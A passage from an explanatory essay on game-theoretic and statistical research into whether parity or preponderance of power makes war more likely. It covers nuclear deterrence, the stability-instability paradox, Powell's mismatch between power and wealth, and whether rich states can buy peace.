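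A division is certain to keep the peace only if each side gets at least what it would expect from war in its own best case. The two best cases can't both happen, but the government has to propose the division before anyone knows whether the rebels will grow stronger or weaker. Taylor's formulas give the following results if war destroys 30% of the resources.

| Strength before the change (government : rebels) | Largest change in rebels' strength | Government's best return from war | Rebels' best return from war | Government shares certain to keep the peace |
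|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | halves or doubles | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 1 : 1 | falls to a third or triples | 0.53 | 0.53 | none |
| 4 : 1 | falls to a third or triples | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 to 0.70 |

Two equal sides can guarantee peace if the rebels' strength might double, but not if it might triple. A government that starts out four times as strong as the rebels can guarantee peace even if their strength might triple, because they would still probably lose. Taylor proves that whenever the possible change is the same size in both directions, a peaceful division can survive the least uncertainty when the two sides have equal arms.

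The result depends on the order of events, because after the change the two sides can revise the division only by fighting. If they could talk again, they would always find a deal, since both know the new odds and war would destroy almost a third of what they are fighting over. This is closer to a commitment problem than to Blainey's argument, which doesn't apply because nobody in the model misjudges anything. Taylor says the size of the possible change can be read as the size of the commitment problem.

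Taylor thinks the assumption fits countries where violence is the only way to change who gets what, and wars in which peace talks are hard to arrange. It fits less well when two states have working embassies, because they can reopen a bargain in days. It might still fit such states if their relative strength could change faster than they could renegotiate.

Taylor's theorem is also about whether peace can be guaranteed, but the government doesn't always want to guarantee it. When uncertainty is low, the government gives the rebels enough to prevent war, and it gives them more as uncertainty grows. Past a certain point, guaranteeing peace would require the government to give up too much. It then keeps more for itself and bets that the rebels are weak, and any further uncertainty raises the probability of war.

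Taylor's result and the example of A's gamble both rest on a less obvious assumption, that surprises are proportional to the rival's strength. Suppose instead that the two sides have 10 units of force between them, and a foreign patron might add 2 units to the rival's force or withdraw 2 from it. If the sides have 5 each, the first side's chance of winning could be anything from 0.42 to 0.63. If the first side has 8 and its rival has 2, its chance could be anything from 0.67 to 1. The range is now wider for the unequal pair. Doubts about how well a rival's troops will fight are probably roughly proportional to the size of its army, but a secret ally or a new weapon might make the most difference to a weak state. Unequal rivals can also be overconfident. Taylor notes that the Russian army expected its invasion of Ukraine to be over in days.

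### Why nuclear deterrence does not need equal arsenals

Nuclear parity usually means that two states have roughly equal nuclear forces. Deterrence between them depends instead on *second-strike capability*, the ability to suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. When both states have it, neither can protect itself by attacking first, a situation strategists call mutual vulnerability.

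If state A has 5,000 warheads and state B has 200, a surprise attack by A that destroys 95% of B's arsenal still leaves B with 10 warheads, enough to destroy ten cities. A's advantage in numbers therefore does it little good. Two states with 1,000 warheads each would be in far more danger if both kept all their warheads at a few airfields that the other could hit. Each could disarm the other by attacking first, and each would know that it might lose everything by waiting. Strategists care so much about submarines because they are hard to find and so likely to survive a first strike. AI that could locate them might weaken deterrence without changing the number of warheads on either side.

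The bargaining example leads to the same conclusion. If each side would lose ten times the prize's value in a nuclear war, fighting makes no sense at any odds of victory. Even if both leaders were certain they would win, each would still prefer almost any settlement. Mistakes about relative strength therefore matter much less here than between equals with conventional armies, where they are very dangerous.

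Some evidence from nuclear crises suggests that having weapons that can survive a first strike matters more than having a larger arsenal. *Survivability Not Superiority* re-examines a data set on these crises and finds that states with an assured second-strike capability were consistently more likely to get their way, though that is not the same as avoiding war. The apparent benefit of a larger arsenal depends heavily on the statistical model, because states with larger arsenals differ from their opponents in so many other ways.

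### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a more stable nuclear balance between two states makes peace between them less stable at lower levels of violence. If both are sure that their mutual vulnerability will prevent nuclear war, a conventional attack looks safer. Scholars now call this idea the *stability–instability paradox*. During the Cold War, American strategists worried that nuclear stability would encourage the Soviet Union to invade Western Europe.

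*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015, unpublished draft) uses a formal model to examine how the nuclear balance affects the risk of conventional war. Suppose state A could destroy most of state B's nuclear weapons by striking first. If a conventional war begins, A will be tempted to do so. B knows this and would rather use its weapons than lose them, so it is tempted to strike first too, despite its weaker arsenal. Both foresee that a conventional war would lead to a nuclear one, so neither starts one. If both have a secure second strike, the temptation to strike first disappears. A conventional war can then stay conventional, so a state that is unhappy with its share may risk one.

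They also tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, and unstable if one of them couldn't. The probability of a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to war, was 950% higher in stable pairs than in unstable ones. This estimate is based on only 46 disputes among a handful of countries. The association could also arise because states build long-range missiles when they already expect trouble with a rival, although Kroenig and Trager report evidence against this explanation.

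Other theorists doubt that a stable nuclear balance encourages smaller wars. Robert Jervis thought that even a stable balance would make a challenger cautious, because it could never be sure of keeping a conventional war under control. In a later model by Powell (2015), a state that commits more conventional force is more likely to win but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) used this model to sharpen the theory. The danger of nuclear war stops India from using its larger army to the full against Pakistan, which gives Pakistan room for small attacks that India would otherwise deter. Low-level fighting is possible here because of the risk of nuclear war, whereas in Kroenig and Trager's model it becomes possible when that risk is gone. Kroenig and Trager accept that results like Powell's can occur, but think they are the exception.

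The usual example is the Kargil War of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. It killed more than a thousand people, but India did not send its forces across the Line of Control that divides the region. The political scientist Paul Kapur, citing India's army chief at the time, attributes this restraint mainly to concern about world opinion, while Šumit Ganguly attributes it to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith don't think the available evidence can settle the matter. Whether nuclear weapons emboldened Pakistan in the first place is also in dispute. The War on the Rocks article *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that they did not.

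### Wars and disputes between nuclear pairs

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, examined the question using much more data. The study covered pairs of states from the whole international system, year by year, and distinguished pairs in which both had nuclear weapons from pairs in which only one did. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reproduced the results with the original data and code, then changed the statistical method and accounted for how often each pair had fought before acquiring nuclear weapons. The conclusions of both studies, given below, compare these two kinds of pairs with pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons.

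| Pair | Type of conflict | Rauchhaus | Bell and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear | War | Much less likely | No significant difference |
| Both nuclear | Lower-level disputes | More likely | No significant difference |
| One nuclear | War | More likely | Not more likely |
| One nuclear | Lower-level disputes | More likely | More likely |

The two studies agree only that low-level conflict is more common when one state has nuclear weapons and the other doesn't. Bell and Miller think this happens because a state with new nuclear weapons takes an interest in more parts of the world, which brings it into conflict with countries it has never fought before. They found little evidence that states rely on nuclear weapons for protection while attacking stronger opponents.

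Rauchhaus's estimates implied that war was about 2.7 million times less likely when both states in a pair had nuclear weapons. In a separate account of their work, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this figure to a computational error. Better software can't fix the deeper problem, which is that Rauchhaus's data contain no wars between two nuclear-armed states. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the raw counts as 0 wars in 805 yearly observations of these pairs and 62 wars in about 454,800 observations of all other pairs.

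At the rate for the other pairs, 805 observations would produce about 0.11 wars, so zero is the most likely result even if nuclear weapons have no effect. But countries such as the United States and the Soviet Union were much more likely to fight than an average pair. If jointly nuclear pairs would otherwise have been twenty times as prone to war as the rest, the expected number of wars would be about two, and the chance of seeing none would still be about one in nine. The record is consistent with either a strong or a weak deterrent effect.

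A count of zero also causes problems for the usual statistical methods. A standard model always fits such data slightly better when the estimated effect of nuclear weapons is larger, so it never reaches a finite estimate. Many researchers, including Bell and Miller, use a correction by the statistician David Firth, which in the simplest case amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table. Beiser-McGrath shows that applying this to the raw counts gives jointly nuclear pairs half a war in 806 observations, more than four times the rate for the other pairs. Nuclear weapons then appear to cause war, although no jointly nuclear pair in the data fought one. *Hypothesis Tests under Separation* (Rainey 2023) identifies tests that still work when one group has no events. These tests can prevent such absurd results, but 805 observations are still too few to be informative about an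 event this rare.

Comparing nuclear pairs with every other pair in the world is also a problem because many pairs were unlikely to fight anyway. Bailo and Goldsmith count 44 jointly nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, of which 25 had no conflict. France and Britain are allies, and China and Israel have no history of fighting. Most pairs without nuclear weapons, such as Tanzania and Turkey, had little reason or opportunity to fight. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, finds that Bell and Miller's result for nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones depends heavily on including these irrelevant pairs.

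In *Ignore the Paradox*, Bailo and Goldsmith (2022) tried to find better comparisons for India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they combined other pairs of states into an artificial pair whose record of conflict resembled the real pair's until the real pair acquired nuclear weapons. They estimated the weapons' effect from the difference between the two records afterwards. Only India and Pakistan around the time of the Kargil War fitted the paradox. Bailo and Goldsmith warn that if the theory has survived largely because of this one case, scholars probably chose it because it seemed to confirm the theory.

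Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in them. Bell and Miller could then be right that nuclear rivals don't clash directly more often than other states, and Snyder could be right that they fight more at lower levels. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) found that opponents of nuclear states use less violence in a crisis, but that nuclear weapons have little effect on the number of crises. This fits better with the idea that nuclear weapons limit how far a conflict goes than with the idea that they remove its causes.

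### Conditions for restraint and for miscalculation

Whether parity is safe should depend on how uncertain the two states are about who would win, compared with how much damage a war would do. Two equally strong states that know each other's armies well, because they fought recently or let inspectors count their weapons, have little room to disagree about who would win. If a war between them would also be long and destructive, even a fairly large misjudgment of their chances won't make fighting look worthwhile. Wright and Mearsheimer should then be right that parity is safe, at least if the two states also divide the benefits about equally, as Powell's model requires.

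Blainey and Reed should be right when the forces are untested or hidden and the expected costs of war are low. In the example of A's gamble, raising each side's costs from 0.1 to 0.2 would make A choose the safe offer at parity. Expecting a short war has the same effect as lowering those costs. Peace is also harder to keep if strength can change suddenly and the two sides can't renegotiate quickly, as in Taylor's model.

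All-out nuclear war would be so destructive that deterrence should prevent it whatever the balance of warheads, provided that enough weapons on both sides would survive an attack. A border clash or a proxy war would do far less damage, so two nuclear rivals can still misjudge each other there, especially if each is confident that the other won't escalate. Yet the hypothesis predicts a risk near zero for equal rivals of every kind. None of these mechanisms would bring the risk that low for two rivals that have untested forces and can attack each other without heavy losses.

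## When power and wealth do not match

A state that is as strong as its rival but holds only a fifth of the territory they dispute has much more reason to fight than one that holds half. The arguments about restraint and miscalculation between equals mostly leave out this difference in holdings. In Powell's model, which includes it, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between a state's power and its share under the status quo, not on power alone.

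### Weaker resistance and larger demands

As the gap in power grows, the weaker state becomes more willing to accept a given demand, but the stronger state demands more. Powell wanted to find out which effect is larger. Suppose a state would lose 0.1 by fighting. With an even chance of winning, it expects 0.4 from war and refuses a share of 0.25. If its chance falls to 0.3, it expects 0.2 and accepts that share.

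But the weaker state's rival may now offer it only 0.15, hoping that it fears war more than it admits. To compare the two effects, Powell had to let the states choose their own demands.

### How the states bargain

In the model, two states dispute a territory worth 1 and take turns proposing how to divide it. A state that receives a proposal can accept it, attack, or reject it and make a counterproposal. Each keeps its status quo share while they bargain, and each prefers gains now to the same gains later. If they fight, the winner takes the whole territory and both bear the costs of war. Both know the odds of victory, but neither knows the other's costs. A low cost can also represent strong resolve.

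Suppose a rich state holds 0.8 of the territory and an equally strong rival holds 0.2. The rival expects 0.5 from war, minus its costs. If those costs are below 0.3, it prefers war to the status quo, and Powell calls it dissatisfied. The rich state can't be dissatisfied too, because it already holds more than it would expect to get from war. At most one state in any pair can be dissatisfied, because their shares add up to 1 and so do their chances of winning.

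If the rich state knew the rival's costs, there would be no war. It would offer exactly 0.4 to a rival with costs of 0.1, and the rival would gain nothing by fighting. War becomes possible when the rich state doesn't know those costs and has to guess how much to offer.

Powell proves that the states do not haggle forever, although in principle they could. A dissatisfied rival never answers an offer with a counteroffer. Doing so would prolong a status quo that it likes less than war, and the rich state would never later concede more than it takes to satisfy the toughest rival it might still be facing. A rival that makes a counteroffer therefore reveals that it is unwilling to fight, and the rich state gives it nothing. The negotiation comes down to how much the rich state offers at the start.

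### The satisfied state's best offer

For the main example, Powell assumes that each state's costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that both states are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average returns. If the rich state offers its equally strong rival a share x, the rival attacks when its costs are below 0.5 − x. The chance of that is also 0.5 − x. These are the returns for a rich state that would itself lose 0.6 in a war:

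| Share offered to the rival | Chance that the rival attacks | Rich state's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no concession) | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The rich state could make peace certain by offering half the territory, but it does slightly better on average by offering 0.3 of it and running a one-in-five risk of a war it expects to be ruinous. A rich state with costs below 0.4 would concede nothing.

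In general, the satisfied state's best offer is the dissatisfied state's chance of winning minus (1 − c)/2, where c is the satisfied state's own cost of war. If that is less than the dissatisfied state already has, the satisfied state leaves the status quo alone. An observer who doesn't know c has to average over all its possible values, and Powell's result for the probability of war is then:

- |p − q| − |p − q|², if the mismatch |p − q| is no more than 1/2
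- 1/4, if the mismatch is larger

The first term, |p − q|, is the risk of war there would be if satisfied states never conceded anything. The second, |p − q|², is the risk that their concessions remove. For the rich state and its equally strong rival, the mismatch is 0.3, so the risk is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21. Concessions prevent only 30% of the wars that would otherwise occur, because 40% of the possible rich states offer nothing and the others offer less than would guarantee peace.

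The curve levels off because every satisfied state makes some concession once the mismatch exceeds 1/2. Beyond that point, if the rival's chance of winning rises by 0.1, the satisfied state raises its offer by 0.1. The two effects Powell set out to weigh then cancel exactly, so the risk stops growing.

### Where parity is safe and where it is not

The table gives the result for several pairs, where q is state A's share and p is its chance of winning.

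| A's share (q) | A's chance of winning (p) | Mismatch | State that might attack | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | A | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | B | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | B | 0.25 |

When the two states hold equal shares of the wealth, war is least likely if they are also equally powerful, and the risk rises as either gets stronger, as the balance-of-power school expects. When state A holds 0.8 of the wealth, war is least likely if A is also much stronger than its rival. The poor rival is then too weak to gain from fighting, and the rich state has nothing to gain from attacking.

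For a state that holds 0.8 of the wealth, the risk of war falls and then rises as its power grows, in the lopsided pattern that the hypothesis describes. The risk is 0.25 when the state is much weaker than its rival and 0.16 when it is certain to win. But the risk is lowest at p = 0.8, not at parity, where it is 0.21, not much lower than 0.25. So the first part of the hypothesis fails in Powell's model unless wealth is evenly divided too.

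The second part is more accurate. No pair has a higher risk than a rich state facing a much stronger rival, and the mismatch can exceed 1/2 only if the richer state is the weaker one. But other pairs can reach the same maximum risk. For example, a state that holds half the territory and is certain to win a war also has a mismatch of 0.5, and the risk is again 0.25.

"Wealth" in the hypothesis also has to mean something that a war could transfer, because the status quo share q is a share of whatever the two states are fighting over. Oil fields and farmland fit well. An invader would probably destroy most of what makes a financial centre such as Luxembourg rich, so its wealth gives a stronger neighbour much less reason to attack than the same amount of wealth in oil fields or farmland would.

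### What the assumed costs determine

The maximum of 1/4 results from the assumed costs and is not a forecast. If costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an average war costs each side half the value of everything in dispute, and some wars cost nothing. Powell notes that the curve would level off at a different height if the limits on costs were different. Repeating the calculation with costs between 0.1 and 1 gives a maximum of about 0.15. With costs between 0.4 and 1, war never occurs because the satisfied state always prefers to concede enough to avoid war with even its toughest possible rival.

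When states expect war to do less harm, a smaller mismatch between power and wealth is enough to bring the risk of war to its maximum. If the harm ranges only from 0 to 0.2, the maximum is still 1/4, but the risk reaches it at a mismatch of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Two states with equal shares would then be at the greatest risk when one had a 60% chance of winning, which many people would still call rough parity.

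The lowest point of the curve depends much less on these assumptions. Powell shows that the risk of war is zero when power matches the status quo, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, provided that neither likes to gamble. This holds even if a state's costs become lower and easier to guess as it grows stronger. If war would cost each side at least 0.1, the risk is also zero for any mismatch up to 0.1. At larger mismatches, the shape of the curve depends on the states' beliefs and attitudes to risk, so Powell says only that the risk "generally" rises with the mismatch.

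Before Powell, Robert Gilpin had argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the victor of a great war divides the benefits to suit itself, and that the next great war comes when power no longer matches that division. Powell reached a similar conclusion by modeling how two states would bargain. Besides holding the balance of power fixed, his model assumes that gaining territory through concessions doesn't make a state stronger, an assumption that might matter a great deal.

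### A reason for the conflicting statistics

Powell's model may help to explain why statistical studies have disagreed about whether parity or preponderance is safer. Suppose a researcher studies many pairs of states that divide the benefits equally. In Powell's example, these pairs have no wars at parity but a 21% risk of war when one state has an 80% chance of winning, so the researcher concludes that parity is safer. A second researcher studies pairs in which one state holds 80% of the benefits, and where the two differ in power, that state is the stronger one. These pairs have a 21% risk of war at parity and no wars when the stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, so this researcher concludes that preponderance is safer. If a third researcher combines the two samples in equal numbers, differences in power seem to have no effect.

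All three measured power correctly but left out the status quo share, as Powell says most studies did. This omission is a plausible explanation for the actual disagreements, but that doesn't show it caused them. Powell also had no good way to correct it. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman measured how much states value the status quo, but for risk-neutral states their measure amounts to assuming that every pair divides the benefits equally.

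### If the rich state cannot make concessions

Herrera and colleagues reach a similar result with a shorter argument. They distinguish a state's military power, which determines its chance of winning a war, from its political power, which determines what it gets in peace. Political power comes from institutions, such as rules about who can propose or block a decision. Institutions usually change slowly, so a state can become militarily strong long before it gains much political power.

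In the simplest version of their model, the states don't bargain. In peacetime each receives a share q equal to its political power. If either attacks, the winner takes everything and both bear the same cost, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The probability of war then equals the mismatch between p and q. For example, a state with p = 0.7 and q = 0.4 gains 0.3 from war on average, before costs, so it attacks if the cost is below 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3.

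This is also the first term of Powell's formula. Powell's satisfied states can make concessions and those of Herrera and colleagues can't, which accounts for the whole difference between the two results:

| Mismatch | Probability of war without concessions (Herrera and colleagues) | Probability of war with concessions (Powell) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
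| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

In Powell's model, the satisfied state usually chooses not to make concessions when the mismatch between power and wealth is small, so it hardly matters whether it can. When the mismatch is large, as when a rich state faces a much stronger rival, the danger to the rich state depends heavily on whether its institutions allow it to make concessions.

Herrera and colleagues use Yemen as an example, though its war was a civil war, not one between states. The Houthi movement had long lacked much political or economic influence, but it gained military strength when parts of the armed forces loyal to former president Ali Abdullah Saleh changed sides. War followed in 2014. The government also faced a separatist movement in the south, so a concession to either group would have angered the other.

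When Herrera and colleagues allow the states to bargain under the threat of force, the states never fight in the one-period game, because both know the odds and the costs and can always find a deal. The mismatch still matters in a two-period version, where a war in the first period also changes who has power in the second. In a single period, a mismatch leads to war only if something stops the states from making the right deal. That obstacle is rigid institutions in Herrera and colleagues' account and ignorance of the other side's costs in Powell's.

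### If one state can issue an ultimatum

In Fearon's model of a take-it-or-leave-it demand, from a 1992 conference paper, relative power has no effect on the risk of war. Powell explains that the demand represents a military *fait accompli*, such as occupying a border province. The change becomes permanent unless the other state goes to war to reverse it.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives a formula for this kind of game that shows why. Suppose A would lose 0.1 in a war, and B would lose either 0.25, with a probability of 60%, or 0.05. A again chooses between a safe offer, which B accepts even if it would lose only 0.05, and a tough one.

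| B's chance of winning | Safe offer to B | A's return from the safe offer | Tough offer to B | A's return from the tough offer | Chance of war after the tough offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

The tough offer is worth 0.06 more than the safe one in every row, so A always makes it and the risk of war is always 40%. A stronger B gets better terms, but A's incentive to gamble stays the same. This changes only when B is extremely weak. If B's chance of winning were 0.1, A could demand everything from the weaker version of B but no more, so the gamble would no longer be worth the risk and A would make the safe offer.

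B's current share doesn't affect this calculation because B can't keep it by refusing A's demand, whereas in Powell's model it can. If B's share is about what it could expect to win in a war, A would gain nothing by attacking. B knows this, so it can ignore A's demands. The safe region around p = q exists because states can refuse demands without starting a war. Baliga and Sjöström therefore describe Fearon's flat line as a special property of the ultimatum game.

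They also point out that if the states are unsure only about preferences, such as how much each minds the costs of war, a mediator could guarantee peace by proposing to divide the prize in proportion to the states' strength. Both would accept this if the only alternative were war. But the rich state in the earlier example would have to give up 0.3 of the territory, and it would rather make its own smaller offer and risk war. The mediator would first have to rule out that option.

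### If both states can seize territory

The simulation in *Jihad over Centuries* produces a hump instead of a valley. Its model comes from *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), which studies land grabs. Two states each hold part of a territory and decide at the same time whether to move troops into the other's part. If only one moves, the other can concede or fight. If both move, neither can back down without humiliation, and war follows.

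Baliga and Sjöström give the 1962 border war between China and India as an example. From 1958, both countries sent forces into mountain regions that had been mostly unoccupied and whose borders they had never agreed on. Neither wanted a war, according to Baliga and Sjöström, but neither could retreat once it had committed itself.

In this model, each state knows how much a war would harm the other. A state that moves alone takes exactly as much as the other will give up without fighting, so its move never leads to war. Each state keeps private the penalty it would face for moving at all, such as sanctions or criticism at home. War happens only when both find that penalty low enough at the same time.

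*Jihad over Centuries* applies the model to European colonizers and the Islamic states of West Africa. The colonizer starts with 0.3 of the territory, a war costs each side 0.2, and a state that moves first improves its chance of winning by 0.2. The published simulation has two periods. Solving the game for a single period with the same values gives these approximate figures:

| Colonizer's military strength | Chance that the colonizer moves | Chance that the Islamic state moves | Chance of war |
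|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

As the colonizer gets stronger, it becomes bolder and the Islamic state becomes more cautious. At first the colonizer's boldness has slightly more effect, so the risk of war rises. Later the Islamic state's caution has more effect, and the risk falls. The risk peaks near parity in the single-period game and at a moderate advantage for the colonizer in the two-period simulation. A very strong colonizer often seizes territory, but almost always from a state that has decided not to resist.

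These figures contradict the idea that war becomes more likely as the mismatch between power and wealth grows. When the colonizer's strength is 0.3, it matches its share of the territory, and Powell's formula gives no risk of war. In these figures the risk is 0.07, because each state is tempted to grab what the other would surrender, even though neither would gain from a war. When the colonizer's strength is 0.8, the mismatch is 0.5, and the risk almost disappears, although Powell's formula gives its maximum of 0.25.

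The two approaches agree about small changes from a balanced starting point. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a small increase in the rising power's strength makes war more likely when the established power is stronger and holds more territory, and the two states are equally likely to challenge each other. They compare this with the mismatch result of Herrera and colleagues. Baliga and Sjöström disagree with Powell about what happens when the rising power becomes much stronger.

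*Jihad over Centuries* finds a similar pattern in the colonial conquest of West Africa. Samori's Wassoulou state imported modern weapons through Sierra Leone and fought the Europeans hard. The Tukulor Empire and the Sokoto Caliphate had far fewer modern weapons and mostly submitted, although a few places with more firearms, such as Kano, fought briefly. The states that submitted avoided a long war but lost their independence. In the simulation, war can still follow such a surrender, and it is more likely in the second period after a very unequal state has given way than after a moderately unequal one has.

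### Which assumption produces which curve

Powell describes one version of Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's model that gives yet another relationship between power and war. In it, domestic politics fixes each state's demands in advance, and the states choose only whether to fight for them. War is then least likely when power is very uneven, as the preponderance school holds. Powell objects that a state will normally demand more when it can get more. With fixed demands, the model includes the weaker side's growing willingness to give way as power becomes more uneven, but omits the stronger side's growing demands.

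| Model | Assumption that matters most | Risk of war as power changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman | Demands don't respond to power | Lowest when power is very uneven |
| Fearon (1992) | Refusing a demand means war | Flat |
| Herrera and colleagues, one period | The peacetime division can't change | A straight-sided valley, lowest where power matches the status quo share |
| Powell | States can keep the status quo, and don't know each other's costs | A valley with its lowest point in the same place, levelling off when the mismatch is large |
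| Baliga and Sjöström | War comes from simultaneous land grabs, and costs of war are known | A hump, falling once the challenger is much stronger |

In these models, parity is the safest point only in the two valleys, and only if the states hold equal shares. The models disagree because they make different assumptions, so the choice between them depends on the dispute. A *fait accompli* is realistic for an empty border region or an undefended island, where troops can arrive before anyone responds. Powell's assumptions fit better when two states have a settled border and long-standing diplomatic relations, and any use of force would mean open war.

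Whether a rich state avoids war with a much stronger rival depends largely on whether it knows how much it must concede. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the stronger state takes as much as the weaker one will give up without fighting, so the weaker state becomes poorer but usually avoids war. In Powell's model, the rich state has to guess how much its rival will accept, and it tends to offer too little to avoid war because it doesn't want to concede more than necessary.

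## Why a rich but weaker state may fail to buy peace

A rich state that fears a stronger neighbour can pay the neighbour to leave it alone or spend its money on an army. If either worked reliably, wealth would protect a state instead of endangering it, and the second part of the hypothesis would be wrong.

Rulers have long bought peace. In 409 Rome gave the Gothic king Alaric 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver to lift his siege of the city. China's Song emperors paid two neighbouring empires in silk and tea. Some such deals held for a while, but no court could enforce them, and many failed. Alaric sacked Rome in 410, and an "everlasting" peace between the Eastern Roman Empire and Persia ended after ten years.

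### How a payment can work without a promise

*Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) uses a model to explain how a rich state may fail to buy peace. In the model, a rich state and a poor one know everything about each other. The rich state can first give the poor one some of its resources, and then either state can declare war. If one does, each decides how much of its resources to put into the fighting. In the basic version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources put into the fighting. The winner takes whatever the war hasn't used up.

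A payment makes war less attractive to the poor state because the rich state has less left to seize and the poor state has more of its own to lose. The poor state then keeps the peace, regardless of what it has promised, because it would gain nothing by attacking.

Suppose two states have resources worth 1 in total, the poor state has 0.10, and everything they put into a war is lost. The poor state would put in all it has, and the rich state would do best to put in 0.22. The poor state would then win about a third of the time, and the winner would get the remaining 0.68. On average the poor state would end up with 0.22, over twice what it has now, so it attacks.

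A payment of 0.12 would give the poor state as much as it expects from war. But the poor state could also spend that money on fighting, and it would then expect 0.25 from war. To keep the peace, the rich state has to pay 0.15, which brings the poor state up to 0.25 and leaves it nothing to gain from fighting. The first row of the table shows this case.

| Poor state's resources | Its chance of winning | Its return from war | Payment that keeps the peace | What the rich state keeps | Rich state's return from war |
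|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.20, with four times the military skill | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

In the second row, the poor state is so poor that satisfying it would cost the rich state more than a war would. Beviá and Corchón find that such extreme inequality is the only obstacle in the basic version of the model, where some payment always prevents war if the poor state has at least 2.9% of the resources. If every combination of inequality and cost of war were equally likely, war would break out in 39% of cases without payments and in 5% with them. These percentages describe cases in the model and don't estimate how often real states fight.

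In the basic version, the poor state never has a better than even chance of winning, so the most dangerous case under the hypothesis doesn't arise. Beviá and Corchón consider differences in military skill, but only in favour of the rich state. The last row applies their equations to a poor state that gets four times as much from each unit of effort as the rich state does. The poor state then has a two-thirds chance of winning, yet a payment of 0.13 is enough to prevent a war that would nearly ruin the rich state. So the rival's strength alone doesn't stop a rich state from buying peace, as long as both states know what war would bring.

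A rich state's payments to a poorer rival can fail to prevent war when fighting destroys almost nothing. If the outcome also depends partly on luck, the poor state's chance of winning is greater than its share of the resources. It might demand nearly half of all the resources to stay at peace, and the rich state would do better to fight.

A payment can also fail to prevent war when the leader who decides would receive a larger share of the gains from war than of the losses, a case modelled in *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2006). Suppose a state has a quarter of its neighbour's wealth and a 20% chance of winning. War costs each side a fifth of its wealth, and the loser also gives up half. A leader who receives the same share of gains and losses will not want this war, but one whose share of the gains is more than one and a half times the share of the losses will. If neither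 leader has such a bias and the states can sign binding treaties, some payment always prevents war, but with a biased leader there may be no payment large enough.

### Concessions that strengthen the rival

Beviá and Corchón also study two periods, but they assume that states can't save resources from one period to the next, so a payment never helps to build a larger army for later. *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1994) treats the possibility that a compromise, such as a payment, will change the balance of power as one of the two most important influences on how power relates to war. Such a change also affects the chance that anyone will enforce the compromise.

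*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that bargain repeatedly over territory, where each gain makes a state stronger in the next round. War need not follow if strength changes smoothly with territory, because there is always a demand small enough that the other state would rather grant it than fight. The stronger state can then take what it wants through a series of small demands. The weaker state eventually loses all or nearly all of its territory if a little more land greatly changes the odds of winning a war, but the concessions stop at a stable division if land matters less.

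War becomes possible when a single concession would make the rival much stronger. Suppose a rich state holds 0.7 of a territory and its rival holds 0.3. The rival has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each state would lose 0.1 by fighting. The rival expects 0.5 from war, so a concession of a little over 0.2 should satisfy it. But suppose any concession above 0.05 includes the far bank of a river, which would raise the rival's chance of winning to 90%. The rich state could then expect nothing from a later war, so the rival could demand almost everything. The rich state does better to fight now, while it still expects 0.3, than to concede more than 0.05. A concession of 0.05 would leave the rival with only 0.35, which is less than it expects from war. So they fight, although both know the odds and what they would lose.

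Money is usually a safer concession than a river crossing or a fortress, because the recipient needs time to turn it into weapons. But if a rich state pays its rival every year, the rival may spend the money on the army that the rich state fears.

### Turning wealth into force

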